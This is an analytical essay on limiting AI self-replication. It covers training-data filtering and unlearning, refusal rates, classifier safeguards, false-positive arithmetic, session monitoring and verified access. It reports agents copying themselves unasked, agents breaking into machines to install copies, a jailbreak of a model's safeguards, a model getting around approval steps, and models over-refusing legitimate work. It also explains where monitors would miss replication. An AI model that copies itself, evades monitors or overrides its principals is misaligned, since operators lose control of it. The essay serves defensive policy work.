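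The government funds much biological research through grants, so it can ask researchers for a signed statement and take the money back if the statement is false. Even in biology, this leaves a large gap. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States takes place in the private sector, where many of these rules do not apply. An engineer who moves a model to a rented server has no grant. A biologist planning a three-year project can tolerate a 90-day review, but it would be absurd for an engineer who may do several such jobs in a week.

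The age of the knowledge matters too. Most DURC review is about results that do not exist yet, or that only one laboratory has, so a committee can still change the experiment or ask a journal to leave something out. The time for doing this is sometimes short. The Dutch officials had a few months. Most of what an agent needs to know to replicate was published in manuals decades ago, so it is too late for a committee to keep it from becoming public.

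In both fields, people often can't judge the result before they do the work. Gronvall says of the 2026 policy, in 虎嗅网, that researchers run experiments because they don't know what will happen. The Australians, for example, expected their experiment to produce infertile mice. In Zhang and colleagues' cluster, the operator told agents to keep a service available, and some started far more copies than it needed. The operator could have honestly signed a statement beforehand that the job involved no unwanted replication, and the statement would have been wrong. An outcome-based rule for replication would require people to make such a forecast about every task they give an agent.

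Dangerous abilities are easier to test for in software, though. A virologist may be unable to find out whether a modified virus spreads through the air without making one that does. An engineer can put an agent on an isolated network, tell it to replicate and count the copies, as Guan and colleagues did 15 times with their worm, and then delete everything. Such a test isn't conclusive, because an agent may behave differently on real servers, but it takes few resources and the engineer can repeat it whenever the model changes.

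## Removing the knowledge from a model

A developer whose model copies itself in such a test can try to remove the knowledge it used, either by filtering that knowledge out of the training text or by "unlearning", which changes the trained model until it no longer has that knowledge. Researchers have tried both methods on biology and hacking, with better results in biology, where the dangerous material is easier to separate from the rest.

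### Filtering the training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages. To filter that text, a developer needs a method that takes little compute to find documents on the unwanted subject, and a more careful method to check them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for biology that could help somebody make a weapon.

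The researchers began with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had identified as close to the subject. A language model extracted technical terms from these papers, and 6,178 terms were left after some weeding. A program then searched about 410 million documents and flagged the 8.42 per cent that contained at least two of the terms. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In the two-stage version, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each flagged document, and they dropped only those above a threshold. With a much higher threshold, they removed 0.94 per cent. Building and running the two-stage filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

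The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted biology, where guessing would score 25 per cent, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered ones about 35. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the answers side by side, the score fell from 36 per cent without filtering to 24 with the strict filter and 26 with the two-stage one, about what guessing would score. Filtering barely changed the average on four general tests, which was 56.1 per cent without filtering, 55.5 with the strict filter and 57.4 with the two-stage one.

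Filtering also held up well when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant papers, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles.

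The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the biology, chemistry and hacking material they used had cost over $200,000 to put together. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but weak for systems administration, because anyone can download the manuals.

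A more serious weakness was that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. Given the summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

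Other experiments suggest that the details of the filter matter a lot. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on code or general knowledge. But when they added the classifier that had done best in their preliminary tests as a second check, the trained model did slightly better on the harmful questions than with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents they used to test the classifier were too unlike real web pages. Anyone building a filter for AI self-replication would have the same difficulty, because there is no large collection of expert-labelled documents to start from.

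Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. Both reductions grew with the size of the model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model against it during pretraining. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

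Token filtering works for medicine because many of the words are specific to medicine. A command that copies a 119-gigabyte model file has the same tokens whether an engineer or an agent runs it, so a finer filter would have nothing extra to remove.

### Unlearning and the loss of nearby subjects

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer who gets it wrong has to train the model again. Unlearning takes much less computing. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other text, then adjusts the model until it performs badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

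Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published an early method along with the test questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Li and colleagues recorded the activations for the prompt "You are a novice at penetration testing" and subtracted those for "You are an expert at penetration testing". The result, *h*, is a direction that leads from expert to novice. They repeated this for other topics, then trained the model to make the following total as small as possible:

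- forget loss = ‖new(*x*) − (old(*x*) + *c* × *h*)‖², for text *x* from the forget set
- retain loss = ‖new(*y*) − old(*y*)‖², for text *y* from the retain set
- total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here "old" and "new" are the activations of the original and the changed model. The number *c* sets how far to push the model towards the novice, and *α* sets how strongly to protect everything else.

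The method removed most of the hacking knowledge that the questions measured, but it also removed a lot of knowledge about ordinary computer security. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (the target) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
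| Computer security | 63 | 50 | 84 | 46 |
| College computer science | 50 | 47 | 67 | 52 |
| All general subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Yi-34B, the larger model, lost 38 points on computer security and fewer than 17 on the hacking questions. The loss in computer security has little effect on the general average because it is only one of 57 subjects. It occurred partly because the retain set consisted of encyclopaedia articles. Li and colleagues had found that using text closer to the target tended to teach the model the subject again, but without such text, the method had no means of preserving introductory security knowledge. They also found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the hacking knowledge, so the method offered little protection for open-weight models.

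They sensibly concluded that unlearning is probably more useful in biology, where some knowledge is mainly offensive, than in cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves both attackers and defenders.

### Cyber and coding knowledge in 2026

Newer unlearning methods do less damage, at least on their developers' tests. *AGT^AO* (2026) reports that a model's score on college computer science went from 50 to 51 after it unlearned hacking, while one older method lowered the score to 15. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) also reports a large loss on offensive-security questions and very little on general computing. The tests have changed less, however. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), from November, still uses multiple-choice questions and the same Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues used. A model that fails multiple-choice questions about hacking may still be able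 to install an inference server.

Code seems harder to remove cleanly. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that existing methods damaged models' basic ability to program. The paper's own method does better, but on narrow targets such as copyrighted code and outdated programming interfaces. Bhardwaj, Doshi and Nagarajan (2026) explain in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that removal is difficult because a model's knowledge is mixed together across its parameters, with no separate part to cut out.

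*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous sentences in the training text but inserts a special marker before them. For biology, ordinary encyclopaedia articles were enough to protect the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add thousands of documents on harmless security topics, which are so similar to the hazardous ones that the model otherwise tended to refuse too much. Their list of offensive tools includes nmap, which administrators use to check what machines and services are reachable on their own network.

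Commercial developers reveal little about what they filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does describe one developer's filter, which removes duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The developer leaves filters for individual harms to the future. Anthropic tried a more ambitious approach while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, ITPro reports. The Decoder describes a big improvement in the model's coding, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, puts its hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6.

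That could mean the attempt worked, though it is hard to tell without scores for a version trained in the usual way. Either way, the attempt would do little to prevent replication, because Opus 4.6 had already taken control of the target in nearly all of Air and colleagues' runs, and the later steps depend on the kind of engineering skill Anthropic was trying to improve.

### Three kinds of text about replication

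No published experiment seems to have tried to filter out the knowledge behind replication. A developer who tried would have to decide which text to remove, and ordinary work depends far more on some of the candidates than on others.

General server documentation is by far the largest category. It includes manuals for remote login, guides to moving large files, and forum threads about services that won't restart. Removing it would make the model useless for much of its paid work, because coding agents routinely need it to install a missing package or find out why a program crashed. The model would also be worse at security work, since the same manuals explain how to restrict a login or close a port. The removal would also be easy to reverse, because many servers have the manuals installed and an agent that had never read one could open it as soon as it logged in.

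There is much less material on serving models. It includes the documentation for vLLM, advice on fitting a model into a graphics processor's memory, and bug reports about inference servers that start but never respond to requests. Some of Air and colleagues' runs failed at this point, so removing the material might hinder a weak model. Removal would make the model less useful to companies that run their own models, and to the developer itself if it uses the model to maintain its servers. An agent with web access could look most of this up. An agent without it would still have error messages and the software's built-in help, and could work out a fair amount by trial and error, as Pan and colleagues' agents did with missing packages.

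The narrowest candidate for removal is writing specifically about AI self-replication, which includes research papers, companies' safety policies, news reports, forum arguments and a lot of science fiction. Few customers would miss it, apart from people who study the risk or defend against it. But it contains very little that an agent needs to copy itself. Even without a published procedure like Pan and colleagues', a capable model can put the steps together from ordinary knowledge. A filter can't hide the idea itself either, because anyone can explain it to a model in one sentence, and a model that has read about computer worms could probably think of it unaided.

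### What a filter would remove: an illustration

Rough arithmetic shows how differently a broad and a narrow filter would behave. Suppose a developer has the same 410 million documents as O'Brien and colleagues, of which 4 million are server documentation, 200,000 are about serving models and 10,000 are about AI self-replication. These last three numbers are invented. For scale, *RedSage* (2026) describes using a classifier to search a web collection of 15 trillion tokens for cybersecurity text. After deduplication, and with some general text mixed in, the result was 46.8 billion tokens, or about 0.3 per cent of the collection.

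The broad filter drops any document with two or more terms from a list such as "SSH", "GPU", "checkpoint" and "daemon". We assume it catches 90 per cent of the server documentation, 95 per cent of the serving material, 60 per cent of the writing on self-replication (much of which mentions no commands) and 0.5 per cent of everything else. The narrow filter uses keywords and then a classifier to find documents about AI systems copying themselves. We assume it catches 90 per cent of the writing on self-replication, 0.1 per cent of the server documentation, 1 per cent of the serving material and 0.01 per cent of everything else.

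| Documents removed (illustrative) | Broad keyword filter | Narrow two-stage filter |
|---|---|---|
| Server documentation | 3,600,000 | 4,000 |
| Serving models | 190,000 | 2,000 |
| AI self-replication | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Everything else | about 2,030,000 | about 41,000 |
| Total | about 5,800,000 | about 56,000 |
| Share of all documents | 1.4% | 0.014% |

About one in a thousand documents removed by the broad filter is about AI self-replication, compared with about one in six for the narrow filter. The narrow filter also removes so few documents that its mistakes would hardly affect the model's general ability. Its error rates are optimistic, though, and the mistakes would cluster in a few subjects, because "replication" can also mean keeping a second copy of a database, repeating an experiment, or a virus copying itself in a cell. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building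 a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that keywords can easily remove specific facts, but that a model is needed to recognise more abstract concepts. It also warns that governments could use the same filters to suppress information they dislike.

Real filters make many mistakes even in biology. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in their tests, but when those tests included ordinary web pages, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subject, but the proportion would be far lower in a real web collection, so a larger share of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

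### Facts and skill

Filtering is much better suited to removing facts, such as which option resumes an interrupted file transfer, than skills, such as noticing that the transfer has stalled, reading the error message and trying something else. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific and engineering knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. But a model can learn debugging from almost any text in which somebody fixes something, and developers also train agents directly on tasks that require it. Removing this skill would remove most of what makes the model useful as an engineer.

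An agent with this skill can look facts up, so it needs to memorise few of them. The biology experiment with the summaries is good evidence for this, although it tested question-answering and not work on a server. O'Brien and colleagues offer the reassurance that when a model can search for dangerous information, a person usually could too, so the model adds little. That makes sense when the danger is a person who learns something from the model, but in replication the agent itself acts on what it finds.

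Guan and colleagues' worm is an even closer comparison because it exploited some weaknesses published after the model's training ended. The model had learned no more about these than if a perfect filter had removed every mention of them from its training data. In most attempts, public descriptions supplied during the run were enough to make up for the missing knowledge.

A filter might still delay an agent without web access or manuals on its machine. It might also help with small open-weight models, which are worse at recovering from mistakes. But anyone who wanted to release such a model could give it ready-made installation tools, as Guan and colleagues did.

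Circuit breaking could in principle close the gap, since it stopped models from using biological text even when the text was provided to them. Applied to server documentation, it would produce a model that can't follow an installation guide. A company that uses an agent to maintain its servers would be unlikely to accept such a model.

### Filtering to change what a model is inclined to do

The best argument for filtering is that it could make a model less inclined to copy itself, even if the model were still able to. A model trained on many stories in which an AI escapes to another server may be more likely to do the same in a similar situation, and removing the stories could make this less likely. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers on how AI systems could deceive or sabotage, partly for this reason. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*,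 an earlier essay, answers the objection that this would waste good training text by pointing out that such writing is a tiny share of the total.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding a shutdown. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which covered most discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems in situations like those in the test, behaving badly for one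 model and well for the other.

| Training text | Bad action, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad action, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, and it lowered scores on general tests by only about one percentage point. Adding good examples worked far better but lowered scores by two to four points. Combining the two gave about the same result as adding good examples alone. Much of the benefit remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, and with a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

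After the same assistant training, a model that had seen extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that seeing such behaviour early may make it easier to train away. O'Brien, who worked on both papers, had suggested something similar with his colleagues in *Deep Ignorance*. They wrote that filtering may work for precise knowledge, but that a model may have to understand some kinds of harmful behaviour to avoid them.

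This evidence is promising but only indirectly relevant to replication. Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI, hundreds of times more text than the narrow filter in the illustration would remove. They trained each kind of model only once, and the models were too weak to work as agents, so nobody knows whether a model that picks the good answer to a written question would also refrain from copying itself to a spare server. A developer could test this with fairly little compute, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. The added documents might describe an agent that has a password for another machine, realises it could copy itself there before a shutdown, and asks its operator what to do.

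They still see a use for filtering out certain details, such as how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, because those details might help a model tell when somebody is watching. The equivalent for replication would be accounts of how defenders find unwanted copies. Removing these from the training text would take little effort, although an agent with web access might find them anyway. Neither the filter nor the good examples would do much about a person who deliberately sets a model to replicate.

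## Refusing, screening and restricting requests

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can decide which ones the model answers. This gives it some control over anyone who deliberately sets the model to replicate, whatever the model learned in training. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain tasks and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and the model's output and block anything that looks dangerous. They then relax these limits for customers whose identity and work they have checked. Of these safeguards, an open-weight model comes with only the trained refusals, and whoever downloads it can remove them.

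### How often models refused to replicate

Air and colleagues left refused runs out of their success rates. The table below includes them.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 15% |
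| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 124 | 62% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 114 | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 421 | 78% | 1% |

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, which cut its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Refusals made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's success rate. Qwen refused in 62 per cent of runs at the first stage, none at the second and 78 per cent at the third. The weights were the same at every stage, so differences in training can't explain the variation, and there were too many runs for it to be chance. Air and colleagues found that refusals varied with how the prompt described the task, which may be part of the reason.

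When the Qwen models refused, they often cited "unauthorized access", so they seem to have objected mainly to the break-in. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often a model would refuse to copy itself to a machine it already had permission to use. An engineer who wants an agent to set up a new server would see such a refusal as a fault.

It is unclear whether the refusals in the table were correct. The researchers owned both machines and needed no one else's permission, so a model that refused was turning down legitimate security research. The same prompt aimed at a stranger's server would have deserved a refusal, and the models had little besides the prompt to tell the two cases apart.

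### The Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable was available to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After a US export order, Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

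Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier anyway, and restored general access to Fable on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

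The 99 per cent figure is for one known technique, not for harmful requests in general. Some of the false positives are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". A user who finds a small gap in the classifier will then most likely get an answer only to a request in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

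Anthropic has also published the four categories that the classifiers are supposed to tell apart:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. It includes ransomware, worms, "self-spreading mechanisms" and moving stolen data out of its owner's control.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing, breaking in, moving from one machine to the next, and persistence, which means keeping a foothold on a machine.
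- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable 5 was meant to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes debugging and "general IT, networking, and cloud administration".

The list does not mention AI models that copy themselves. The table shows where the steps of a replication would probably fall.

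| Step | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Scanning the internet for a machine | Low-risk dual use |
| Breaking in | High-risk dual use |
| Logging in with a valid password | Benign |
| Copying the weights | Benign, or prohibited if the weights are stolen |
| Installing and starting the inference server | Benign |
| Making the copy restart after a reboot | Benign, or high-risk if it counts as persistence |
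| The whole sequence, repeated by each copy | Prohibited, if it counts as self-spreading |

Several steps change category depending on facts that the request may not contain, such as who owns the weights. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for high-risk work, where the difference between a legitimate and a harmful case is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It decided to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

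Passing blocked requests to an older model is a sensible compromise when only the newest model has the dangerous ability. The user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets nothing that wasn't available before. But it would do little against replication. Opus 4.6 could already replicate in most runs, and Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, can presumably do at least as well. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but a fallback that relies on the older model being too weak would fail here.

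### Complaints and later changes

Developers soon complained about Fable 5. Before the suspension, The Register, a technology news site, reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the safeguards had blocked a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". After the relaunch, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, one user was switched to Opus whenever they asked the model to search source code for unused lines. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most. Words such as "hook" and "unsafe" in a file could trigger the switch, although "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust. Microsoft's Detours library also does hooking, so the classifier had trouble with the same kind of software as the export controls of 2013.

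The complaints closest to systems administration are the least precise. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) mentions reports of false positives on standard backend and system-configuration queries, but nobody had counted them. Complaints are also poor evidence of how often false positives occur, because people rarely post about requests that went through.

Another safeguard limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and at first users could not see when it applied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic later apologised, made the safeguard visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A hidden limit is particularly bad for engineers because, if the model gives poor advice about a cluster for training models, they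 can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguard has limited its answer, and they may spend a day testing it.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for security workers across the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

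Anthropic has loosened the safeguards twice since. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, it promised users of its coding tool about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1 could now look for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still sent penetration testing and exploit writing to its Opus models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests of Fable 5.2, in November, had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

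If the two figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Better classifiers account for only part of the drop. Anthropic also decided to allow vulnerability finding, which reduced the number of blocks without requiring a more accurate classifier. Even after the first round of changes, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

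Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made a classifier more precise in biology, where it had initially blocked almost everything. Staff rewrote the rules that define allowed and restricted content, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. It worked because a question about a blood test differs in content from a question about making a virus more dangerous. Anyone writing such rules for replication would struggle to define what makes a harmful request different.

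A benchmark of harmless administration tasks would measure over-refusal far better than complaints do. Anthropic's published results hint at what it might find. When safeguards interrupted a task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, Anthropic scored Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero on that task. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Anthropic didn't publish the number of interruptions. Developers could count interruptions on tasks such as installing and repairing inference servers, and report the number next to the score.

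### Why nearly all the alarms would be false

Suppose people use a model for 10 million infrastructure sessions, 10 of which involve harmful replication. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. These numbers are illustrative.

- Harmful sessions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Legitimate sessions flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000
- Share of flags that are right: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 50,000) ≈ 1 in 5,000

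At ten minutes per flag, human review would take over 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person, to find about ten cases. The developer could instead pass every flagged session to another model automatically, which would cost almost nothing per session but annoy 50,000 customers. It couldn't treat a flag as proof of wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

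For one flag in ten to be right, the classifier could raise only nine false alarms for each harmful session it caught, or about 89 in total. Its false-positive rate would have to be 89 ÷ 9,999,990, about 1 in 112,000. It would have to make over 500 times fewer mistakes on legitimate work while still catching 99 per cent of the harmful sessions.

The available figures for real safeguards are far from this. SOCRadar, a security company, cites early data from Anthropic that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. The other sessions, up to 5 per cent, include correct blocks and cover biology and other subjects, so their share is not a false-positive rate for server work. But it is up to ten times the 0.5 per cent in the example. Anthropic expected its safeguard on AI development to affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. If most of those blocks were mistakes, even that rate would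 be more than thirty times too high.

The result depends heavily on the invented number of harmful sessions. With 10,000 of them instead of 10, about one flag in six would be correct. Nobody knows the true number, and it could rise quickly if criminals took up self-copying agents. If it did, a developer might reasonably accept a rule that would be absurd today.

### What a whole session adds

A single request is weak evidence of self-replication because the same request also appears in legitimate work. Suppose that one infrastructure session in a million involves self-replication, that every such session includes a transfer of a very large model file, and that one legitimate session in a hundred does too. Seeing the transfer makes replication a hundred times more likely, but that only raises its probability to about one in ten thousand.

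The sequence of events can be much more informative than any single step. Few administrators extract a password from a web application, log in with it and then install a language model, as Air and colleagues' agents did, although each step occurs in legitimate work. The system could raise an alarm only when both the first classifier and a second check on the whole session flagged it. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, the example would produce about 250 false alarms and still catch 9.8 of the 10 harmful sessions. Roughly one alarm in 27 would be right, and a small team could review them all.

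It is too optimistic, though, to assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An authorised penetration test that ends with installing a model would probably fail both for the same reason. A session can also begin too late to include the revealing part. In Air and colleagues' two-agent runs, a monitor that saw only the copying agent's session would have seen it log in with a valid password and install some software.

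When there is no break-in, the best clue in the session is probably the operator's instruction. A monitor that can read both the instruction and the agent's actions can check whether anyone asked for a copy. This would help with an agent that was told to tidy up log files but started an inference server on another machine. It would help less in Zhang and colleagues' cluster, where the instruction to keep a service available justified some copies but not ten.

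Linking several sessions requires the developer to keep records of them. Many companies dislike this because their sessions contain private code and customer data. Anthropic is building a system that stores these records on the customer's cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. That protects privacy, but a customer may not recognise a sign of replication that the developer has seen elsewhere.

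### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI also try to learn more about their customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026. In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI was extending its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI divided access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

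| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First level | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Daybreak Blue: finding vulnerabilities, incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| Higher levels | Red Team Access: authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access: authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Daybreak Red: models trained for cybersecurity, for authorised vulnerability research and security testing |
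| Forbidden at every level | Includes mass destruction of data, denial of service, extortion and anything with stated malicious intent | Compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond it |
| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Only on systems the user has explicit permission to test, with no access for the clients themselves |

To separate forbidden from dual-use work, Anthropic starts with the technique, while OpenAI puts more weight on permission. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's rules defined prohibited uses as those that are "almost always used maliciously". Customers could use the ordinary application to unlock dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not prohibited uses. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of a system, including through dual-use activities "without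 proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The American export rule on intrusion software has a very similar test.

OpenAI's wording fits replication better. It covers an agent that installs itself on a machine without the owner's permission, but not an engineer who moves a model to her company's new server. Under Anthropic's approach, somebody has to decide whether the engineer's automated deployment is a "self-spreading mechanism". But OpenAI usually can't see whether someone has given permission. It sees an account, a prompt and some commands, and has to trust the customer about the rest.

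The identity checks make lying harder. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide a registration number. A penetration-testing company that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof of its work, and must attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer in October because of high demand. Approved users still have some permitted work blocked.

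In the essay *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton compares the system to banks' checks on their customers. A bank confirms who the customer is, learns what normal activity looks like for that account and watches risky customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but knowing what is normal helps least with replication, because one more copy is normal activity for a company that starts and stops copies of models all day.

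These checks were also designed for security professionals. Anthropic tells other customers that they don't need verification for everyday secure development, and most administrators would see no need for it until a classifier interrupted their work. Requiring every administrator to register would mean checking a very large number of people to find a few malicious ones, some of whom would pass. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

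Verifying customers' identities can still reduce the number of false flags. Suppose that verified organisations account for 8 million of the 10 million sessions in the example, but only one of the 10 harmful ones. If the developer applied the classifier only to the other 2 million, it would flag about 10,000 legitimate sessions instead of 50,000 and catch about nine harmful ones, roughly one fewer than if it screened every session. About one flag in 1,100 would be correct, which is still too few for anyone to act on a flag alone.

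### When the agent acts on its own

That calculation assumes that harmful sessions come mainly from dishonest customers. The developer's customer checks would not catch an honest company's agent that copies itself unasked, because the company's registration number is genuine, its staff have passed their background checks, and the agent is using the company's account.

Verified companies may be the most likely places for self-replication to happen, because they have the graphics processors, the stored passwords and the agents with permission to use both. If nine of the ten harmful sessions came from their agents, exempting these companies from the classifier would leave the developer with one case to find among 2 million sessions. The problem can also arise without an exemption, because verified access is meant to make the safeguards interrupt less often. OpenAI also lets approved customers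 use the models in automated pipelines, where a person may not see each command before it runs.

Anthropic presumably wrote the security conditions with thieves in mind, but some of them would also help against unwanted copies. At least every seven days, customers with Defense Access have to replace the keys that let their software send requests to Claude, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use such long-lived keys at all. If an agent copied its harness and key to another machine, the copy would stop working when the key expired, unless it could get a new one. Key expiry wouldn't limit an agent that installed an open-weight model.

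Developers are also training agents to stay within their permissions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, describes a model that looks for exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first, so OpenAI was not relying on that training alone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But the model could still sometimes get around approval steps and the classifiers that decide which actions an agent may take without asking.

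## Possible legal definitions of replication, tested on the same cases

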